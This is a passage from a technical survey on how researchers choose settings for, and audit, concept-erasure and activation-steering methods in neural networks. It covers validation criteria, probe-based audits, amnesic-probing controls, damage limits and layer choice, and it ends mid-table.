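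Another response to noise is to repeat the training. *SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, chooses its settings by average worst-group accuracy and also considers their stability across random seeds. Repeating the training reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from having few validation images in a group, because every run uses the same images.

Using a separate environment doesn't require a group label for every example, but the researcher must know which environment each example comes from. The result depends on how different the environment is. In the two-number example, the mixed probe still scores higher in an environment with 80% agreement, because the two probes are equally accurate at 78%.

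*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses this approach for models that must work in new hospitals. In its experiments with artificial spurious correlations, the researchers control the correlation's strength in each environment, and they set it in the validation environment to fall between its training and test values. With real data, a researcher would need both labels for at least a sample of the new environment to check how often they agree.

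Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how strongly the choice of criterion can affect a comparison between methods. They trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods and seven image collections. Each collection has several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and the researchers hid one at a time for testing. They chose among 20 random settings in three ways:

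- **Training-domain validation** uses held-out examples from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a model without one of the training domains, tests it there, repeats this for each training domain and averages the results.
- **Test-domain validation**, also called oracle selection, uses held-out examples from the hidden domain itself.

The starkest results came from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning features from which the same linear classifier works best in every domain.

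| Test accuracy | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| IRM, Colored MNIST | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| Ordinary training, average of seven collections | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |

IRM is almost 12 points better than ordinary training when researchers choose its settings on the test domain, but no better otherwise. The settings that worked were among the 20, but the training domains did not identify them. Leave-one-domain-out validation did even worse, with accuracies below the 50% expected from guessing. This method assumes that the training and test domains are samples from one larger pool, and a few domains with very different colour correlations give little information about such a pool.

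Averaged over all seven collections, however, ordinary training scored only about two points lower with training-domain validation than with test-domain validation. In most of the collections, the style of the images changes between domains but the relation between image and label does not. Same-distribution validation can therefore work under shift, but it fails when a feature that predicts the label in the validation data stops doing so later.

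Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers should label oracle results as such and limit access to the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains, because it is harder to fit settings to all of them than to one. For time series, *WOODS* (2022) similarly defines a score based on the worst domain, using validation examples from every domain. These criteria suit researchers who can collect labelled examples from the domains where a model will be used, but they no longer test performance in an unknown domain.

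The problem persists in newer work. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, still relies mainly on training-domain validation and adds oracle selection. It acknowledges that the training domains may represent the test domain poorly and that oracle selection makes results look too good.

### Evidence closer to erasure

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested these criteria on RR-ClArC, a method closer to representation editing. RR-ClArC finds the direction of an unwanted concept in a network's representations, then trains the network further with a penalty on sensitivity to that direction. Small changes to the method's settings could cause drastic changes in accuracy. The researchers chose the settings by average group accuracy on validation data and found this unreliable. Two competing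 methods had the same problem to a lesser degree because they had fewer settings to search.

Average group accuracy was still useful in some cases. In one comparison, the model with the highest validation score was also the best on the test data. But on the Follicles dataset, the study also used group labels from SpRAy, which looks for spurious features by clustering explanations of a network's predictions. With these labels, the relation between validation and test accuracy disappeared, and choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random. The study suggests that SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation from the one in the test, and a group-based criterion can only protect against the correlation that its labels describe.

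The criteria differ in the labels they need and in how directly researchers have tested them on erasure:

| Criterion | Labels needed for validation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same-distribution accuracy or loss | the label being predicted | erasure and ordinary classifiers |
| Worst-class accuracy | the label being predicted | ordinary classifiers |
| Group-balanced score | concept and task | erasure, as part of JSE's stopping rule; RR-ClArC |
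| Worst-group accuracy | concept and task | ordinary classifiers |
| Separate environment | the label being predicted, and where each example comes from | ordinary classifiers |
| Test-domain validation | the label being predicted, on examples from the test domain | ordinary classifiers |

Holstege and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to judge finished edits, not to choose their settings. One could also choose settings with it, by training a task classifier after each candidate edit and keeping the edit with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. In the two-number example, this would select the right edit, which is removing the concept axis. The task classifier's worst-group accuracy is 84.1% after that edit and 56.2% after removing (1, 0.8).

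High worst-group accuracy would not show that an edit removed the concept, however, because a classifier can also score well by ignoring whatever the edit left behind. Holstege and colleagues also compared JSE with group-weighted training, which leaves the representation unchanged and trains the last linear classifier on a sample balanced across the four groups. On Waterbirds at 90% agreement, its worst-group accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 87.8% for JSE, and at 95% agreement it was three points higher than JSE's. The representation still contained all the information about the background, but the classifier had learned to rely on it less. This simpler method may be enough if the aim is only a task classifier that works when the correlation changes, rather than removal of the concept.

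## Audits: measuring what an edit removed and what it damaged

Worst-group accuracy cannot show what an edit removed, so researchers also test the edited representation with probes that were not used to make the edit. They also have to test for properties that the edit should have preserved, because setting every representation to zero would remove any concept completely, along with everything else. An audit therefore gives at least two numbers for each setting, one for removal and one for damage, and researchers have to decide how much damage to accept for a given amount of removal when they choose a setting.

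### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues express completeness and selectivity as scores between 0 and 1. They edited BERT's representations of sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". They hid the verb, and BERT had to prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and were supposed to leave the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys") unchanged.

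For each property, a judging probe outputs a probability for "singular" and one for "plural". Completeness compares these probabilities after the edit with a target, using the total variation distance δ. With two values, δ is the difference between the two probabilities of "singular". If an edit should turn singular into plural, the target is 100% plural:

completeness = 1 − δ(after, target)

This equals the probability of "plural" after the edit. If an edit should remove the property, the target is an equal probability for each of its k values:

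completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × δ(after, target)

The factor k/(k − 1) makes the lowest possible score zero. With two values, completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability of "singular".

Selectivity compares the probabilities for the other property before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before)/m

Here m is the largest possible change. If the probability that "keys" is singular falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the change is 0.3, m is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.67.

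Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S). An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is close to zero, so its reliability is too.

The test set held about 305,000 sentences, the 20% left over after training both kinds of probe. Only about 50,000 of these have a noun of the "keys" kind, so the selectivity scores depend on those 50,000. Canby and colleagues tried every rank from 0 to 40 for INLP and RLACE, and 29 radii for the gradient-based edits. The table shows the most reliable setting of each method in the last layer. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, was the most reliable of three gradient-based edits.

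| Method | Setting | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | rank 8 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | rank 33 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.112 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that after INLP, the judging probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. By this measure, neither erasure method came close to removing the property, even at its best setting.

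Training the judging probes on data in which c and t are independent prevents the error that validation accuracy led to in the two-number example. The probe for c then relies only on the first number, and the probe for t only on the second. Removing (1, 0) sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged, so completeness and selectivity are both 1. Removing (1, 0.8) gives a completeness of only a little over one half and a selectivity below 1, so reliability is higher for the correct edit, (1, 0).

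### How far to trust the judging probes

Canby and colleagues still used validation accuracy to choose the judging probes for this audit. The candidates were linear probes with four learning rates and nonlinear probes with 36 combinations of depth, width and learning rate. The independent data kept a probe from being selected for relying on the other noun, but it could still have relied on some third property that nobody measured.

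Accuracy is also an odd criterion for choosing probes, because completeness depends on their probabilities. Suppose two probes both predict "singular" after a removal edit, one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.70. They are equally accurate, but completeness is 0.02 with the first and 0.60 with the second. Choosing probes by their loss, which penalises misplaced confidence, would suit completeness better.

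In the last layer, the probe for the noun before the verb was 88.4% accurate, which is only about seven points above chance because about 81.5% of these nouns are singular. If a probe ignored the representation and always gave "singular" a probability of 0.815, every edit would score as perfectly selective. The selectivity scores may therefore miss some of the damage. The probe for the subject was 99.4% accurate, compared with a chance level of about 70%.

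The low completeness of the erasure methods may also come from the judging probes. AlterRep uses the same probe directions as INLP, yet its completeness is 1.00 and INLP's is 0.33. Canby and colleagues suggest that distribution shift explains the gap. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a sentence with a plural subject, so a representation pushed towards "plural" resembles ones the judging probes were trained on. Erasure methods try to create a representation without grammatical number, and the probes were trained on nothing like it because every English subject has number.

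Two edits that remove the same information can differ greatly in completeness. Suppose a representation is a single number that averages 10 for plural subjects and 12 for singular ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and that both are equally common. The best judging probe switches from "plural" to "singular" at 11. Projecting out this direction sets the number to 0 for every sentence. No new probe could then recover the property, but the judging probe would classify every subject as plural with near certainty, so completeness would be 0. An edit that set the number to 11 for every sentence would remove exactly as much information and have a completeness of 1. LEACE would do this because its formula preserves the overall average, unlike the projections that Canby and colleagues used for INLP and RLACE.

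Pushing also has an easier target than erasing. In this example, moving the number to 8 or to −100 counts as a complete change to "plural", whereas complete erasure requires exactly 11. The authors conclude that the low scores come from a problem inherent in erasure, not from any particular method. Their results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the edited vectors had shifted to one side of the probes' boundary. Adding the average back after each projection would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

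The choice of probe depends on what will use the edited representation. A frozen network was not trained on edited vectors, so it may make errors on them just as a frozen judging probe does. If someone will train a new classifier on the edited representations, a new probe is the better test. Canby and colleagues note that the target then changes from equal probabilities to the label frequencies, because a new probe can always learn those frequencies.

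They also passed the edited last-layer representations to BERT's final prediction step. Without an edit, BERT chose the right verb 98.62% of the time. For most methods, more reliable settings lowered this accuracy more, largely because they were more complete. But the gradient-based edits lowered it most at strengths above their most reliable one, where completeness was nearly perfect and selectivity was much lower. Choosing the strength of these edits by reliability would therefore not give the largest effect on behaviour.

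### Random directions as a control

In amnesic probing, a loss of task accuracy after an edit is the finding, because it suggests that the network had used the erased property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical properties from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the word was visible in the input, and BERT was right 94% of the time.

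They ran INLP until a linear probe scored within one point of the majority class on development data. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. An edit that large would damage almost any information, so the researchers also tested removing the same number of random directions. They counted a property as used only if erasing it did more harm than the random removal.

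Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, lowered word-prediction accuracy to 61.9%, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%. Erasing information about where phrases start did no harm, although a probe could predict it with 85% accuracy before the edit, against a chance level of 59%, so high probe accuracy did not show that the property mattered for word prediction. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure. But with only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

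Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and added two erasure methods. Each cell of the table shows BERT's accuracy after the edit, followed by its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine part-of-speech tags | Coarse part-of-speech tags |
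|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original experiment | 7.1% / 12.3% | 12.3% / 56.5% | 61.9% / 89.7% |
| INLP, replication | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In the replication, INLP failed the control for two of the three properties. For the fine tags, this reversed the original conclusion about whether BERT uses them, apparently because INLP ran for more rounds. It stopped when a probe reached chance, which took 13 rounds in the original experiment and 17 in the replication, removing 585 and 765 directions. The damage from INLP itself hardly changed, but the random control fell from 56.5% to 4.9%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to random factors such as the initial weights of the probes.

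Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions and passed the control for every property. A researcher comparing the methods by probe accuracy would often have preferred INLP. A probe for dependency labels scored 9.7% after INLP and 14.3% after each of the other methods, where chance was 11.4%. INLP also had the lowest probe accuracy for the fine tags. Mean projection and LEACE had lower probe accuracy than INLP only for the coarse tags.

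Removing 45 random directions does almost no harm, but this control may be too easy because it matches mean projection in the number of directions removed, not in the size of the change. For dependency labels, the average cosine similarity between representations before and after the edit was 0.83 for mean projection and 0.97 for removing equally many random directions (1 means that two vectors point the same way).

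In the replication, the control for INLP on the coarse tags is a better-matched comparison. It removed 240 random directions and gave the same similarity as mean projection for dependency labels, 0.83. BERT's accuracy was 90.2% after the random removal and 79.5% after mean projection, so mean projection did more damage than a random change of that size would. The result for LEACE on the coarse tags is less clear, because it also left BERT at 90.2% but changed the representations somewhat less. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs, so small differences deserve little weight.

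A further control tests whether an edit removed too much. The researchers attach the correct value of the erased property to each edited representation, retrain the last step and check whether accuracy recovers. In the replication, accuracy after erasing dependency labels recovered to 87.1% with INLP, 96.8% with mean projection and 96.6% with LEACE. INLP had therefore destroyed information that the labels could not replace. Accuracy can rise above the original 94% because attaching the labels and retraining improve it even without an edit, by three to four points in the original study.

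Neither control solves the problem of correlated labels. In the two-number example with 98 numbers of pure noise added, a frozen classifier predicts t from the sign of the second number without ever using the concept.

| Change to the representation | Accuracy for t |
|---|---|
| none | 84.1% |
| remove (1, 0.8) | 59.8% |
| remove a random direction | about 84.0% |
| remove (1, 0.8), attach c, retrain | 91.4% |
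| no removal, attach c, retrain | 93.0% |

Removing the mixed direction does far more harm than removing a random one. Attaching the concept label then raises accuracy above its original level, because c alone predicts t 90% of the time. Both controls would lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the classifier had used the concept. The comparison in the last row shows only a small loss. Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of false positive in real text classifiers, and Elazar and colleagues themselves warn that INLP can remove features that only correlate with the property.

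### Setting a limit on damage

The third approach is to fix the acceptable damage in advance and remove as much as possible within that limit. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) compares erasure methods this way. The paper's own method, also called MANCE, repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and shifts each representation to weaken the probe's prediction. It keeps only the part of each shift that lies along directions in which nearby unedited representations vary. MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ also removes the two directions in which the variances of the concept classes differ most.

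MANCE runs for 60 rounds, and each round produces a candidate edit. Avitan and colleagues train new probes after each round and record two quantities:

- leakage, the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe for the concept minus the accuracy of always predicting the majority class
- damage, the fall in a probe's accuracy on a control concept that the edit should preserve, counted as zero if accuracy rises

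Among the candidates whose damage is within the limit, they choose the one whose leakage is closest to zero, whether positive or negative. Suppose three candidates have leakage of 6, 2 and 0 points and damage of 1, 2.5 and 4 points. With a damage limit of 1 point, they choose the first candidate. With a limit of 3 they choose the second, and with a limit of 5 the third.

The text experiments cover three concepts in each of 13 language models, for 39 settings in total. The concepts are gender in biographies, the safety of an answer, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The control concept for gender is profession. Some edits exceed the limit at every round, so the paper also reports coverage, the number of settings in which a method has at least one candidate within the limit. The table gives average leakage in percentage points, then the number of settings within half a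 point of chance out of those covered. Obliviator is an earlier nonlinear method, described in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026).

| Damage limit | LEACE | INLP | Obliviator | MANCE+ | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18.3 (5 of 38) | 14.1 (7 of 38) | 4.3 (13 of 39) | 1.4 (23 of 38) | 1.6 (19 of 33) |
| 3 points | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 13.8 (7 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 1.0 (25 of 39) | 0.0 (32 of 37) |
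| 5 points | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 13.7 (8 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) | 0.7 (29 of 39) | 0.0 (34 of 38) |
| 10 points | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 13.6 (8 of 39) | 2.7 (17 of 39) | 0.6 (30 of 39) | 0.0 (35 of 39) |

The best method depends on the limit. At the 1-point limit, MANCE+ had lower leakage than MANCE++, reached chance more often and covered five more settings. At every looser limit, MANCE++ had lower leakage and reached chance in more settings. LEACE and INLP do poorly mainly because they aim to stop only linear probes, and the probe used in the evaluation is nonlinear.

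Average leakage is hard to interpret without coverage, as LEACE's results in the image experiments show. These experiments cover 40 face attributes in CelebA, and the control concepts for each attribute are the five others most correlated with it. LEACE's average leakage was 3.9 points with a damage limit of 1 point and 6.2 with a limit of 3. LEACE makes the same edit whatever the limit, so the average rose because coverage increased from 20 attributes to 37 and the added attributes were harder to erase.

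The paper's coverage figures are inconsistent. One table shows Obliviator within the 1-point limit in only 13 of the 39 text settings, with zero leakage, while the table behind the figures above shows it within the limit in all 39, with 4.3 points of leakage. The zero seems to be an average over only the 13 settings where erasure had succeeded.

Coverage also depends on which control concepts the researcher picks. At a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ covered 39 of the 40 attributes when the controls were the five least correlated with the target, but only 19 when they were the five most correlated. Choosing weakly correlated controls can therefore make an edit look harmless. Avitan and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure accounts only for the listed concepts.

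### Choosing and reporting on the same examples

Avitan and colleagues measured leakage and damage on the test examples at every round and used those same measurements to choose which round to report, so the reported leakage is biased low. They had a separate validation set but used it only to decide when to stop training the probes.

The size of the bias depends on the number of test examples. Each text setting has 2,400, which gives a standard error of about 1 point near 50% accuracy. Suppose 20 rounds within the limit all have a true leakage of 2 points. If their errors were independent, at least one round would appear within half a point of chance about 73% of the time. The rounds share their test examples, so the true probability is lower. The image settings have only 300 test images, so the standard error can reach 2.9 points.

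This makes the counts of settings "at chance" less reliable, but it cannot explain the gap between 18.6 points for LEACE and almost zero for MANCE++. It also favours methods that produce many candidate edits, and LEACE produces only one. Choosing the round on the validation set instead would remove the bias.

Even a separate validation set can mislead if it is small. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) audits image generators for traces of erased concepts such as "cat". It compared two ways of averaging features on 40 validation cases and adopted the median, which beat the mean by one case. On the test cases, the median succeeded in 1 of 40 and the mean in 4 of 40. The audit then went back to the mean, a choice based on test data.

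The judging probe in the MANCE experiments may also miss information that remains after the edit, because it is weaker than the probe that guides the edit. It has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the guiding probe has 512 units and trains for 800. At the 5-point limit, its accuracy on gender was within 0.1 points of the majority rate for most of the language models. A probe would score this close to the majority rate if it gave the majority answer to almost every example. That could happen because no information is left, or because the probe trained too briefly to find it.

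Testing with other kinds of probe would help tell these apart. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* adds a network with five hidden layers and random forests, which combine many decision trees, and keeps the highest accuracy from several runs or depths. It also checks whether a flexible probe can fit even its own training data. If the probe cannot, the case for successful erasure is stronger, because poor generalisation does not explain the failure.

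### What each criterion assumes about damage

The harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S) weighs removal against damage differently for each edit. A small gain in completeness offsets a loss in selectivity (S/C)² times as large. That factor is about 5.5 at INLP's best setting, 0.5 at AlterRep's, and 0.2 at FGSM's. It comes from the formula and doesn't depend on the edit's purpose, so a hospital that must hide an attribute and a researcher who wants to avoid side effects would get the same ranking.

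*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) also combines removal and damage in one score, which compares the target concept's drop in accuracy with the average drop for other concepts. Averaging can hide severe damage to one concept among many small changes. The same can happen with MANCE's five control attributes, and with reliability when there are several properties to preserve.

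Under a damage limit, any reduction in leakage, however small, justifies any damage up to the limit, and no reduction justifies more. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), extending the eraser's training from 200 to 500 epochs (passes through the data) lowered gender accuracy on the BERT biographies from 60.4% to 54.7%, close to the chance level of 53.7%. Profession accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.3%. If damage is the drop in profession accuracy from the 200-epoch version, a 3-point limit would rule out the longer training and a 5-point limit would select it. The paper used 500 epochs because that gave the strongest erasure of the lengths tested.

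Some researchers avoid choosing a rate or a limit by looking for a Pareto-optimal setting, one that no other setting beats on erasure without doing worse on preservation. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) chose among 30 combinations this way, on a separate validation set. Usually several settings are Pareto-optimal, including very weak and very strong edits, so choosing among them still requires a judgement about damage. The paper also chose its settings on images of celebrities and applied them to every other kind of concept, which assumes the same trade-off suits them all.

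The random-direction control tests whether the damage is specific to the directions removed. It does not determine how much damage is acceptable or how much to remove. Amnesic probing used probe accuracy to decide how much to remove. The control can reveal that an edit has destroyed most of the representation, as it did for INLP, but it cannot be used to choose between two edits that both pass.

In the two-number example, any damage limit up to 24 points selects the right edit, because removing (1, 0.8) lowers task accuracy by 24.3 points and removing (1, 0) doesn't lower it at all. Like JSE's comparison with the task, the limit rules out edits that hide the concept by removing task information. But the audit would then report 27.3 points of leakage, all from the task information that remains.

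Low leakage can also mislead when the two labels are associated, as gender and profession are in the biographies. MANCE++ brought gender close to chance while keeping most of the accuracy on profession. The result of He and colleagues implies that even if MANCE++ had hidden gender completely overall, the edited representations would still reveal gender within at least one profession. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage only across all professions combined. If the edit has to hide gender from someone who already knows a person's profession, the researcher would need to measure leakage within each profession before choosing a round.

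## Behavioural tests: whether the best-probed layer is the best layer to edit

An edit can change what every probe predicts without changing the network's output. A researcher who steers a language model towards cheerful writing cares about the output, but first has to choose which layer to edit. Several studies from 2026 compared the layer where a probe is most accurate with the layer where steering works best.

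### How a layer can be easy to read and useless to edit

Take any score based on the output, such as how much more probable the model makes "Paris" than "London". Let g be the gradient of this score at a layer, a vector that records how fast the score rises as each number in the representation increases. Adding a small multiple α of a steering vector d then changes the score by about

α (g·d)

The layers after the edit determine g, but a probe's accuracy depends only on where the representations of the two classes lie at the edited layer. So g·d can be zero even when the probe is perfect.

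The best-probed layer may not be the best layer to edit if an edit there comes too late. Suppose that at layer 6 one number in the representation equals +1 for happy stories and −1 for sad ones, plus standard normal noise. The best probe at that layer is 84.1% accurate. Layer 8 copies the number to the position of a later word, and the network computes its answer from the copy. Later layers halve the noise in the original number, so a probe on it at layer 12 is 97.7% accurate. But changing the original at layer 12 cannot affect the answer, whereas changing it at layer 6 would.

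Later layers can also cancel an edit. If each one removes 30% of the displacement that reaches it, less than 3% remains after ten layers.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, saw signs of both problems in speech recognition. They tried to help groups of speakers whom recognisers often mishear by adding a vector that points towards a group with fewer errors, then used probes at later layers to follow the shift. In Wav2Vec2, a recogniser from 2020, adding a "male"-to-"female" vector near the start of the network raised the share of male clips that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8.1% to 99.9%. At the final layer, that share was about 40% with or without the vector, differing by no more than one percentage point. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

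In Whisper, another speech recogniser, the effect of a similar edit persisted to the last layer of the encoder, which processes the sound, and raised the share there from 5.1% to 96.5%. The decoder, which writes the text, made little use of the change, and the error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

Whether an edit works also depends on its direction. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate how happy or sad a story was after each sentence. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering with the probe's weights at a single layer was ineffective, and the researchers think this is because later layers corrected the change. Steering at seven layers at once worked, and so did steering at one layer with a difference of means.

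### Where probing and steering peak

Bourrel and colleagues ranked each recogniser's layers by probe accuracy and by the largest reduction in errors from steering at any strength. For the speaker's sex in Whisper, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at layer index 9, while steering helped most at index 23, one before the last layer. For the speaker's age in HuBERT, a third recogniser, the correlation was 0.64. The probe was most accurate at index 13 and steering helped most at index 12.

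A correlation over about 25 layers is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.4 for Whisper and from 0.3 to 0.8 for HuBERT, and both should be wider because neighbouring layers resemble each other. The two cases probably differ, but probe accuracy might still be of some help in choosing a layer in Whisper.

The effects were also very small. In the 22 settings that the researchers reran, steering never lowered the error rate by as much as 0.7 points, and only nine of the reductions were clearly different from zero. When effects are this small, noise can change how the layers rank and pull the correlation towards zero. Steering may also change how the network represents a voice without correcting any misheard words. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a layer controls the concept that the probe detects, although it is a good test of a fairness method.

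Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, measured the same concept in the representation and in the output. They steered three models that accept text, sound and images towards emotions such as joy, and scored the models' text with a separate classifier. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 1 the last, the best layer for probing ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 and the best for steering from 0.48 to 0.74. In one model the best layer for probing came before the best for steering, so choosing a layer somewhat earlier than the best-probed one would not be a reliable rule either.

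In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe was most accurate at the last of 28 layers. An edit there can only affect the final step, which turns the representation into word probabilities. Editing that layer raised the classifier's average probability of joy by 0.02, the same as an edit in a random direction.

The paper's headline figure is that steering in the middle-to-late layers was about 26 times as effective as steering at the last layer alone, but the larger effect, a 0.55 rise in probability, came from editing four layers at once. A single edit at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer. With only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the layer 18 edit just includes zero and overlaps the interval for the last layer. The evidence favours the earlier layer, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

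Wang and colleagues also measured probe accuracy for this model in an unusual way, training the probes on sound or images and testing them on text. Ordinary validation accuracy, with training and test examples of the same kind, might have peaked at a different layer.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the layer where an ordinary probe is most accurate can be a poor layer to steer. The study used prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", and tried to steer Gemma 2 2B towards a particular wrong answer. A logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer for all five kinds of prompt. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the probe's most accurate layer raised the probability of the target word by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 points at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, steering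 at the probe's most accurate layer worked much better, raising the probability by 11.3 points out of a possible 13.0.

Billa's explanation is that a probe with 2,304 dimensions can always find some direction that separates two groups. Class imbalance may be a simpler explanation. The description suggests that the probe had to separate prompts with the target answer from all the others. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had that answer, so always guessing "other" would be 97.7% accurate. For arithmetic, the same guess would be 88.1% accurate. If this was the task, accuracy would be high at every layer whatever the representations contained, and chance differences would decide which layer scored highest. A measure that does not depend on how common each label is might have shown differences between the layers.

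### The best direction for a probe

Even at a good layer, the probe's own weights may be a poor choice of steering vector. As the comparison of INLP with RLACE showed, a probe's weights and the difference of class means usually point in different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions between these two:

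w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ d

Here d is the difference of means, Σ_W is the within-class covariance, and the result is rescaled to unit length. When λ is small, the result is fully adjusted for the spread within each class, as in a good probe. As λ grows, it approaches the direction of d.

To compare the directions fairly, the researchers adjusted the strength of each one until it changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations of concept and model, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that probed best. They repeated the comparison at ten depths, and in 59 of 60 cases the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions.

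The example that explained INLP's many rounds suggests a reason. In it, the class means of two numbers differ by 10 and 1, and the numbers have standard deviations of 5 and 0.25. Adding the difference of means moves the numbers by 2 and 4 standard deviations. An equally long push along the probe's weights barely moves the first number but moves the second by 40 standard deviations, a combination that no real input would produce.

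The difference of means was not always the best choice. For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes was 27% to 56% more effective, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. These results are for directions computed from a formula, so trained probes may behave somewhat differently.

### Two scores that often find a good layer

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ranked layers by how well the classes separate along the steering vector itself. They projected each training representation onto the difference of means and computed the discriminability index

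d' = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average projections of the two classes and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. Building the steering vector already requires these representations, so the index needs no further runs of the model.

The tests covered five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions in which one option showed the behaviour. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs. Steering only at the layer with the highest d' took five runs and recovered a median of 83% of the gain at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest d' and keeping the one that did best on validation questions took 15 runs and recovered 97%.

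The medians do not show some failures. In Llama 3.1, steering towards hallucination at the layer with the highest d' raised the share of hallucinated answers from 36% to 48%, while steering at the most effective layer raised it to 80%. Each test set had only 50 questions, so smaller differences between layers mean little.

When the models wrote free text instead, the results depended on which representations the researchers used to build the vector:

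| Setting and source of the vector | Gain recovered, top layer | Gain recovered, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Only the vector from the last token (word or part of a word) of the response did clearly worse than in the multiple-choice test. It also gave the weakest steering overall.

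Billa's own proposal, the Linear Accessibility Profile, replaces the trained probe with the model's output matrix, which normally converts the last layer's representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Billa applied this matrix to every layer, a technique known as the logit lens, and counted how often the correct answer scored highest. The profile also records how much better a nonlinear probe does and how strongly small random changes at each layer affect the output.

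Across layers, the rank correlation between the logit lens's accuracy and the effect of steering ranged from 0.63 to 0.92. In Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens was most accurate at layer 22 for prompts about London. When pushed towards "Paris" at that layer, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A push at the middle layer changed nothing.

Part of the correlation comes from depth, because both the logit lens's accuracy and the effect of steering tend to be higher in later layers. With depth held constant, the correlation in Gemma was 0.51. A much simpler rule, always steering at the second-to-last layer, would have achieved at least 99% of the best possible effect for three of the five kinds of prompt, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography.

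The layer chosen from the profile achieved at least 99% of the possible effect for all five, but only when Billa left out the final layer. With the final layer included, it was the one chosen for geography, where it achieved only 0.1%. The profile can also be wrong about a whole concept. For even and odd numbers, the logit lens was right 27% of the time, but steering hardly worked, because the steering vector ranked more than 13,000 other tokens above "odd".

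### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Score for ranking layers | Effect of steering | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
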